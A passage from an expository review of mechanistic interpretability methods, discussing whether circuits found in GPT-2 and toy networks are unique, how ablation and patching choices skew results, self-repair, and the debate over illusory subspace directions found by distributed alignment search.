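Subcircuit 34 had the best average score across the four tests, but not by enough to convince the author. The author then ran further tests that treated each subcircuit as a single unit and exchanged it between runs on different inputs. Restoring the subcircuit's original activations, or corrupting them, did not separate the best candidates. They differed when the author exchanged everything except the subcircuit to see how much the rest of the network could do, and subcircuit 34 scored highest on this test.

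Even so, "34" specifies only which neurons to keep, and several choices of connections between those neurons scored exactly the same on all the tests. The experiments therefore narrowed the set of explanations but did not reduce it to one. They tested a single tiny network, and how far apart the subcircuits seem depends on giving equal weight to four tests that measure different things.

### Do language models have the same problem?

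One objection is that toy results may not carry over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can pass a faithfulness test by getting four answers right. A language model's task has thousands of inputs, so a test on it should be harder to pass by accident.

Chen and colleagues looked directly for multiple circuits in GPT-2. They first found a set of connections that could do the task from the sentence about Mary and John with everything else set to zero. They then searched again, penalising the reuse of connections from the first set. Both circuits chose the right name every time. They had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct connections across the two.

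Chen and colleagues conclude that the same network contains largely separate mechanisms for the same task, but their figures make this less certain. They describe the overlap between the two circuits as close to chance. The circuits share 96 connections, about twice the 46 expected from random selections of the same sizes in a network of about 32,500 connections. Removing the first circuit also reduced the network's accuracy to 46 per cent, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. If the two were independent, like A and B, the network should still have been able to do the task using the second. Either some of the shared connections are vital or other parts of the network interfere when the first circuit is gone.

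When they ran the search 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. They present this as evidence that there is no common core. Yet those 11 connections, which include the three described above, could do the task alone with over 90 per cent accuracy. Removing the three from circuits already found reduced average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When the search had to avoid all three, it never produced a circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

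They answer that this core is indispensable only if we treat the task as a single task. They split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names, searched each group separately, and found a sparse and accurate circuit for each that contained none of the three connections. This result fits the framework of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, in which changing the inputs changes the question, but it is weaker evidence against a common core for the original task.

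Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits. Suppose each connection adds a small amount to the right name's score. Tens of thousands of connections can be combined in so many ways that many different subsets will add up to nearly the same total. If a circuit only has to rank the right name above the wrong one, any total high enough to do that is sufficient. The argument assumes that contributions approximately add up, which is true only within limits.

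Some of the variety comes from the search methods. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal makes little difference. In the two-pathway network, it would delete whichever of A and B it visited first and then keep the other. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer of GPT-2, it returned different circuits. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

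Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports an experiment on five Pythia language models. In each test, the model saw a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and had to produce the word that followed it the first time. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and ran a control with a natural mixture. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each model, 75 in all.

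The circuits for rarer words were larger, and each band had connections of its own, so the circuits looked specialised. But connections found for one band also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The same tests showed that the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

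Different sets of connections may each be able to do the same task, so two proposed circuits are not necessarily rival explanations. They are rivals only when researchers also claim that theirs are the connections the network normally uses, or give incompatible accounts of what the connections compute. Finding many faithful circuits therefore does not by itself show that there are many equally good explanations.

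Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined a related question for small groups of neurons in three language models. One prompt asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched each of their 4,096 subsets with activations from a prompt asking who the main character is, to see whether the model would prefer "Simba". He repeated the procedure for other two-step questions.

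Patching all 12 neurons shifted the preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary. In one model, four neurons were enough for the *Lion King* question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the shift.

Alternatives were much more common when the right answer's original lead was small. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern still needs to be tested on new questions. It is plausible, though, because a small lead is easy to overturn in several ways. Whether a group of neurons looks unique then depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer.

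### Does an explanation have to be unique?

A realist about circuits believes that a network implements a particular algorithm and that a good explanation describes it. Finding many faithful circuits doesn't refute this view. The two-pathway network has three faithful circuits, but {A, B} correctly describes how the output arises, and the other two are incomplete. The mistake was to treat faithfulness as sufficient evidence that a circuit is correct. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that realists need identifiability as much as anyone. If their evidence fits several algorithms, they have no grounds for saying which one the network implements.

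The most promising remedy is to test explanations against more queries about the network. An explanation that is perfect on a long list of queries is also perfect on any shorter list taken from it, so adding queries can rule out perfect explanations but never create new ones. A stricter error measure can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the network's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6 per cent under the first requirement and 34 per cent under the second.

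Higher overlap does not prove that an explanation is better. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching the complete vocabulary forces a circuit to keep connections that have nothing to do with choosing the name. Adding queries also has a limit, because nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate two circuits in a language model. Even interchange interventions can be too permissive if researchers allow very flexible maps between the algorithm and the network.

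Stricter tests may also rule out every small circuit. In the two-pathway network, the only explanation that passed was the complete network, and in the XOR network, extreme interventions outside the circuit made every subcircuit fail. A copy of the whole network would pass any test, but it would not simplify anything. Researchers who want a short explanation therefore have to decide which interventions it doesn't need to predict correctly.

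That choice leads naturally to *pragmatism*, the view that explanations are tools and that several useful ones may be enough. On this view, researchers should ask whether a circuit lets them predict and control the network for a given purpose, but need not ask whether it is the only correct one. Chen and colleagues take a similar position when they describe each circuit as one valid realisation among many.

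The two-pathway network shows both the appeal of pragmatism and its limits. An engineer who wants to make the network smaller can rely on {B}, delete A, and get the same output on every input. An engineer who wants to switch the behaviour off needs {A, B}, because ablating B alone would achieve nothing while A still worked. Someone who needs to know what happens when a fault sets A to 1 also needs {A, B}. Which explanation is good enough therefore depends on the purpose, but once the purpose is fixed, facts about the network determine whether a given explanation is good enough.

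Pragmatists therefore still need experiments. A circuit that proves useful on one set of prompts may fail on another, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that causal analysis is needed to determine when success should carry over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which is sympathetic to pragmatism, adds that a method can score well on a practical benchmark but no better than it would on a random network.

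Pragmatists and realists can both accept the paper's practical advice, which is that researchers should report every explanation that fits the evidence, not just the one their method happened to return. For example, if they set A to 0 and see no change, they should report that {A} is false and that {B} and {A, B} remain possible. A pragmatist may find either of these good enough for their purpose, while a realist can see that the next step is to set A to 1.

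## Can the assumptions behind an ablation be checked?

Researchers can trust an ablation more if they first check that it worked as intended. Some checks are easy because researchers can inspect every activation in a network. Others require them to decide exactly what the circuit is supposed to explain.

### Does the replacement value only remove information?

An ablation can remove information that later layers use, and it can also give them false information, because they process whatever value researchers insert. Li and Janson call these effects *deletion* and *spoofing* in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Suppose a head normally carries a signal for "Mary", and researchers replace its activation with one from a sentence about Tom. This deletes the signal for "Mary" and inserts one for "Tom", and either change could lower performance.

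To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson look for the replacement that does the least damage. *Optimal ablation* sets a component A to the constant a* that keeps the network's output closest to the original:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average, over inputs x, of L(M(x) with A set to a, M(x))

Here M is the full network and L measures the difference between two outputs. Because a* is the same for every input, it cannot carry information about any particular input. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean activation and improve it in small steps.

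An invented example shows how much the replacement can matter. A component takes the value 5 on nine inputs out of ten and 15 on the tenth. The network outputs this value unchanged, and L is the absolute difference between the outputs.

| Replacement | Average error |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.0 |
| Mean (6) | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 |
| Value from a random input | 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 |
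| Optimal constant (5) | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |

No replacement that ignores the input can give an error below 1.0, which is the error from the best constant. Li and Janson prove that the best constant always sets this minimum. The error from a random replacement is an average of the errors from the constants it might take, and none of those is lower than the best constant's. Li and Janson attribute any damage above the minimum to spoofing.

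They measured the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John. For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 33 per cent of that of mean ablation, 18 per cent of that of resample ablation and 11 per cent of that of zero ablation. Taking the mean over sentences with unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did, changed the first figure only to 32 per cent. By this reasoning, about two-thirds of the effect of mean ablation on a typical component is damage from the inserted value.

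The choice of ablation method also affects which circuits researchers find. Li and Janson searched for circuits whose outputs stayed as close as possible to the full network's. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best under optimal ablation had an output gap 62 per cent smaller than the best under mean ablation and 88 per cent smaller than the best under resample ablation.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand also looks much better under optimal ablation. With the other methods, search algorithms found circuits with fewer connections and a gap about 85 per cent smaller than that of the hand-built circuit. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on the hand-built one by only 29 per cent. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, since careful study of the network probably identified the important parts. This is reasonable support for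 a new method, but it assumes that the hand-built circuit is roughly right, so researchers cannot use it to test that circuit.

Optimal ablation may also understate a component's real contribution. It measures the damage done by whichever constant replacement keeps the output closest to the original, even if that constant works through some unusual effect on later layers.

### One circuit, many scores

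*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices in designing an ablation, and the replacement value is only one of them. Researchers also choose how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, and which token positions to include. They can destroy the original signal or restore it, and can intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

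They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had originally scored 87 per cent for faithfulness. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, and only at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent. This is awkward because that version of the test matches the original explanation best. Resample ablation tended to give lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position lowered them further. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

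Even the order of averaging and dividing can change a circuit's score. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, so a circuit can have a good average score and still behave unlike the network on many sentences.

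Such disagreements can arise without measurement problems, as Miller and colleagues showed with a network whose workings they knew. The network was built with Tracr, a tool that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. At each position in a string, the network calculates the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its attention heads uses each character's position, which it gets through a connection from the input. Resample ablation makes this connection seem unnecessary, because the positions are the same for every string and the information is left intact. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection seems essential.

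Earlier researchers tested three circuit-finding algorithms that use resample ablation, but compared their results with the circuit that is correct under zero ablation. All three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections and compared all three with the circuit that is correct under resample ablation, each algorithm recovered that circuit perfectly.

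One reply is that a clearly stated question determines the right ablation. Researchers who want to know everything the network needs to produce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. If they assume that the next word is a name and ask only how the network chooses between names, they should use a method that preserves what all the sentences have in common. Miller and colleagues largely agree, since they conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. On this view the two Tracr circuits answer different questions, so they are not rivals.

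The reply resolves some disagreements but not all of them, because researchers who agree on the question still have to check how well their method approximates the answer. Suppose the question is how well the network does, on average, when a head's activation is replaced with one from an unrelated sentence. The exact method is to try many such activations and average the results. Mean ablation instead averages the activations and runs the network once, which can give a different result because the later layers are nonlinear. Using a single resampled activation avoids this problem but gives a noisy estimate of the average.

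### Noise, metrics and prompts

Researchers using activation patching also have to decide how to corrupt the prompt. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared two common methods. *Token replacement* swaps a key word or phrase for a similar one, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". *Gaussian noise* adds large random numbers to the vectors that represent the key words.

An influential earlier study used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with token replacement. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

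The two methods also identified different heads as important in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in the sentences about Mary and John, and counted a head as important if its patching effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they used noise, one head that helps the network notice the repeated name appeared to harm its performance.

The name movers' attention suggests why. On ordinary sentences, they give "Mary" 58 per cent of their attention. Token replacement reverses the roles of the two names but preserves this pattern. With noise, the name movers give 26 per cent of their attention to "Mary" and 21 per cent to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean activations recovered the full logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Noise had therefore disrupted more than the information Zhang and Nanda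 meant to remove, and they recommended token replacement wherever possible.

Li and Janson later tried a third option for factual prompts, replacing the subject's vectors with an optimal constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five neighbouring attention layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent. In the middle of the network, the effect was moderate with noise but almost absent with the optimal constant. Noise therefore seems to overstate some effects and understate others, so researchers cannot correct for it by assuming that the error is always in the same direction.

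A poorly chosen metric can cause an experiment to miss an important component. Negative name movers lower the right name's score, so restoring one in the corrupted run should make that name less probable. But the name's average probability in that run was only 0.03, so no head could reduce it by more than that. A head had to reduce it by at least 0.027 to count as important. One of the two negative name movers reduced it by only 0.022 and went undetected, whereas using the logit difference as the metric revealed both. Researchers can check for this problem by looking at the metric's value in the corrupted run before patching.

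The results also depend on which word is corrupted. Corrupting the second "John" failed to reveal most of the name movers, but changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every technique.

Researchers can test whether their prompts engage a proposed mechanism by writing some on which it should fail. On Wang and colleagues' account, GPT-2 small rules out the name that occurs twice, so it should make more errors when both names are repeated. When they added "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the story, the network ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time. The rate was only 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated "John" instead, so the extra words alone did not cause the errors. But any rival explanation in which the network counts names would predict the same result.

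### States the network never reaches

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise put the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text. Later research found that gentler interventions do this too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use geometry to show why. Suppose that a network's ordinary activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1 around the point (0, 0). A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. Both values are normal individually, but ordinary activations never combine them. With enough patches, this happens for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

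Grant and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods each produced activations that differed more from ordinary activations than ordinary activations differed from each other.

An unusual activation does not necessarily invalidate an experiment. If a later layer responds only to whether a number is positive, replacing 2 with 9 makes no difference to it, even if 9 never normally occurs alongside the other activations. But an unusual activation may switch on a dormant pathway, which could make the result misleading.

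Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score puts the input in class A. Each class has two possible inputs. The intervention shifts each B activation by the average difference between the classes, which is supposed to turn it into an A activation.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
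| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both shifted activations score above zero, which suggests that the intervention works, but the first does so only because of unit 3, which no ordinary input activates. A researcher who looked only at the first activation's score would wrongly take it as evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

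Comparing which units are active before and after the intervention would reveal the problem. Grant and colleagues also suggest moving the shifted activation to the nearest mixture of real A activations. Here this removes the effect, which they take as confirmation that unit 3 was responsible. However, the nearest mixture is the average of the two A activations (last row of the table), and the network does not assign that average to class A either. Mean ablation also inserts an average of ordinary activations, and such an average can be a state that the network never reaches.

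Some side effects do not show up in the experiment. In an extended version of the example, a shifted activation gives the expected answer, A, in some contexts. In others it gives a third answer, C, which the unaltered network would not have given there. To rule out such side effects, researchers would have to test every possible context.

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with a method that learns which directions in an activation to swap. They trained it to produce activations close to ordinary ones with the same properties. On an artificial task, this reduced their measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. Methods with lower divergence also tended to work better on groups of classes not used in training. Lower divergence reduces the risk of activating a dormant pathway but doesn't eliminate it. Grant and colleagues have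 no general way to distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, partly because whether it is harmful depends on what the researcher is claiming.

### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They searched again for heads that directly influence the output and found the eight backup name movers. Four of these already closely resembled name movers before the ablation, while the rest behaved in more varied ways.

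Wang and colleagues suspected that this resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

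McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the most likely next word, with all other layers held at their original outputs. The *total effect* is how far that logit changes when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers are allowed to change. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more, and later MLP layers that had been lowering the word's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

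Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on general text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If an ablation removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5 to a logit and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so that ablating a useful head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by applying a standard percentage.

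Some self-repair does not involve another component taking over. Just before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter. The network then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that is left. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component reacts,

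change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit was 15, the ablation removes a contribution of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in scale hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this only a rough guide. They avoid zero ablation partly because it can change the scale most.

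*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points to another source of apparent repair. In five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the layer immediately before them has written. This happens on nearly every token, without any ablation, and the reversal grew or shrank when the researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down. Ablating the earlier layer therefore also removes the reversal, so the output changes less than the layer's own contribution would suggest, even though nothing has detected or repaired the damage.

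Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup name movers. Rushing and Nanda suggest instead that the backup heads and the regular name movers may respond to the same signal, with the regular name movers usually acting first because they are in earlier layers. On general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also start copying names when researchers give them the residual stream that the regular name movers read.

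Researchers can look for compensation by comparing direct and total effects, as McGrath and colleagues did. This works well for heads that write straight to the output, like the name movers. It is much less informative for the S-inhibition heads, which work by influencing other heads and so have little direct effect to compare. Researchers can also ablate the suspected substitutes, or hold later components at their original outputs during the ablation so that they can't compensate. But holding them fixed combines an ablated head with later outputs from a run where the head was intact, a state the network would not normally reach.

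### Why no drop is weaker evidence than a large drop

Self-repair makes a missing effect harder to interpret than a large one. In the earlier example with invented numbers, head group X produces the behaviour under H1, and group Y produces it under H2. If there is a 20 per cent chance that compensation hides the effect of ablating X, a drop favours H1 by about 15 to 1. The probability of seeing no drop is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23 under H1 and 0.95 under H2, so that result favours H2 by only about 4 to 1. If the chance of compensation is 50 per cent, a drop still favours H1 by 10 to 1, but the absence of a drop favours H2 by less than 2 to 1.

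Partial compensation is less of a problem. If later layers restore 70 per cent of a contribution of 2 logits, the remaining drop of 0.6 is still easy to detect. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so the important ones stand out even when ablation understates their effects. Components near the borderline are the most likely to be misclassified. But a narrow task can be an exception, as with the name movers, a central group whose effect disappeared almost entirely.

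A drop in performance is strong evidence only if the ablation method is unlikely to cause one by itself. Spoofing can cause a drop, and later components may work badly when they receive an unfamiliar activation. This is a serious concern with zero ablation, which in Li and Janson's measurements had about nine times the effect of optimal ablation on the median component.

Researchers can make a result more convincing, whether it shows an effect or none, by choosing a method that is biased against it. Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, so if performance still collapses, a defender of a rival circuit can't blame the choice of constant. Finding no effect is stronger evidence if researchers used a harsher replacement and stopped later components from reacting.

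### Which checks depend on the explanation?

A check is most useful in a dispute when supporters of both rival explanations can accept its result. For most of the assumptions, they can agree on the measurements but may need their own explanation to interpret them:

| Assumption | What researchers can measure without the circuit explanation | What they need an explanation to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement value is neutral | How much damage different values do | Which information the ablation should remove |
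| The network stays in ordinary states | How far activations depart from ordinary ones | Whether the departure matters for the claim |
| Nothing compensates | Which later components change their output | Whether these are substitutes or part of the circuit |
| No new route opens | Which units become active only after the intervention | Whether the effect depends on those units or on the normal route |
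| The metric tracks the behaviour | The logits of every word in the vocabulary | Very little, once they agree what the behaviour is |
| The prompts engage the mechanism | How results vary between prompts | Which prompts ought to engage it |

The assumption about the metric is the easiest to check. Assumptions about compensation are harder, even though the changes in later heads are easy to see, because whether those heads belong in the circuit depends on what the circuit is meant to describe. Wang and colleagues included the backup name movers in theirs, but someone who wanted to describe only what the network does without ablation could reasonably leave them out.

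Of the assumptions behind an ablation, the neutrality of the replacement value depends most on which explanation is correct. If the S-inhibition heads pass on the name to avoid, a neutral replacement removes the name and keeps its position, but if they pass on the position, a neutral replacement removes the position and keeps the name. Measuring the damage can't show which replacement is neutral, because that depends on what the heads carry, which the two sides dispute. They can still make progress if they agree on a replacement in advance and each predict what the network will do with it.

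## Does a successful patch show the route the model uses?

A patch can produce the output that one group's circuit explanation predicted when the network does not normally compute its answer that way, because the patch may work through a dormant pathway. This can happen even if two groups with rival explanations agreed on the patch in advance. The risk is greatest when researchers patch only part of an activation and let an optimiser choose which part.

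### Patching along a direction

Networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for a *direction* in the activation, a weighted combination of neurons whose total tracks the information. They can then patch along that direction and leave the rest of the activation alone:

patched activation = b + (v · s − v · b) v

Here b is the activation on the base input, which the network is processing, and s is the activation on the source input. The vector v has length 1 and points in the chosen direction. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

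Many researchers find v with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts v until patching along it makes the network's outputs match a proposed algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. DAS optimizes only for this match in outputs, so it may find a direction that the network does not normally use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first represents a feature of the input, but no later component reads it. Later components read the second, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. The base activation is (−1, 0) and the source activation is (1, 0).

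Along the diagonal, v is (0.71, 0.71), so v · s is 0.71 and v · b is −0.71. Multiplying the difference, 1.41, by v gives (1, 1). Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), and the output changes.

| Patch | Patched activation | What later components read |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along the diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Along the other diagonal | (0, −1) | −1 |
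| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The diagonal patch works because it combines two unrelated directions. The value along the first direction, which Makelov and colleagues call *causally disconnected*, differs between the inputs. The diagonal converts this difference into a change along the second direction, which they call *dormant*. If another component normally carries the same feature to the output, the diagonal patch will look like evidence that the patched component carries it too.

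Patching the whole activation is a useful control because it inserts a state that the component produces on the source input. If part of the activation normally carries the feature to the output, patching the whole should usually have an effect too, because it includes that part. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for the network to respond roughly linearly. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation has an opposing effect. In the table, the two diagonals have effects of 1 and −1, which cancel.

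The control can't distinguish a component that is irrelevant to the feature from one that contains two real signals that cancel. It can also miss an illusory direction in a component that also carries the feature by a genuine route. Makelov and colleagues give an example in which an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. Only the third number carries the signal to the output. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, and so does patching the whole activation. But patching along the diagonal of the first two numbers gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

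### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. The S-inhibition heads send the name movers information about which position to avoid attending to. MLP layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found that it made no significant contribution. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the layer's hidden neurons that seemed to carry the position, and another in the residual stream just after the layer.

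They patched each sentence with activations from a version that introduced the two names in the opposite order. If the patch transferred the position, the network should give the wrong name. They measured how much the patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100 per cent brings the difference to zero, and a larger one makes the network prefer the wrong name on average.

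| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP layer 8, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

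The "ignored part" of a direction, its *nullspace* component, is the part that has no effect on later computation. The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons, but its output to the residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions have no effect on that output. For the direction in the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that does not affect where the name movers attend.

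Patching the learned direction in the MLP layer removed nearly half the logit difference, while patching the whole activation slightly increased it. Removing the ignored part of the direction also eliminated most of the effect, even though patching that part alone did nothing. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. It also closely resembled the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, which Makelov and colleagues had calculated without DAS.

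Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the MLP layer contains two real position signals that cancel, partly because strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so such a direction does not depend on anything the layer learned in training.

They found the same pattern for factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a learned direction could make the network complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect vanished when they removed the ignored part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They showed that such patches are closely related to a method for editing facts by changing an MLP layer's weights. This could explain why such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

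### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it answers (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

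Wu and colleagues first object that removing the part of a direction that the output ignores can make a sound direction look illusory. In the network with activation (x, 0, x), the third number clearly carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. When they patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the first vector, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

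That figure arises because Wu and colleagues did not rescale the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1. They expected rescaling to make the sound direction look worse, but it restores the full change to 5, and it does the same for the illusory diagonal. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the sound direction. The test fails to expose the illusory direction in this network either way, which supports their objection.

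They also argue that inputs make activations vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, and that a genuine representation can include those directions. If later layers ignore a large part of a direction, that is therefore a reason to suspect an illusion but not proof of one.

They also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They repeated the search and obtained interchange-intervention accuracies similar to the original ones, 4 per cent in the MLP layer and 70 per cent in the residual stream. But they consider 4 per cent a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage reduction in the logit difference can be trivial. If the right name's probability falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

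In these sentences, though, the logit difference started at about 3.5. Removing 46.7 per cent of it would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because several components often share a signal and three such shifts would change the answer.

The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The training may have found a direction that only makes the network give the source prompt's answer, which would be little evidence of how the network retrieves facts. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, where they tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates.

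The deeper disagreement is over what an explanation has to do. Wu and colleagues judge an algorithm by how well it predicts and controls the network under intervention. If it predicts every result correctly, they count it as a faithful explanation for those interventions. Makelov and colleagues also want it to describe the route information takes when nobody intervenes. In the example with two numbers, a researcher can predict and control the output perfectly by patching along the diagonal, although the feature never reaches the output that way on ordinary inputs.

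Prediction and control are not enough to decide between rival circuits when the dispute is about what the network normally does, though they may be enough for a pragmatist who only wants to steer the network. But Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true explanation. They also assume that attention heads and MLP layers are meaningful units. If researchers could freely mix activations from different components into new units, it would be much harder to call the MLP direction illusory.

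### How often do patches take the wrong route?

Patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-activation patching on the CausalGym benchmark. They suspected that the training objective caused this, because it keeps rewarding DAS for a larger effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input. This held across fourteen models at the last state before the output.

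A larger effect is therefore not, by itself, better evidence that a direction carries the feature. Even for the apparently sound direction in GPT-2's residual stream, patching the direction alone had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7 versus 123.6 per cent). This doesn't discredit the direction, which passed other checks, but it isn't evidence for it either.

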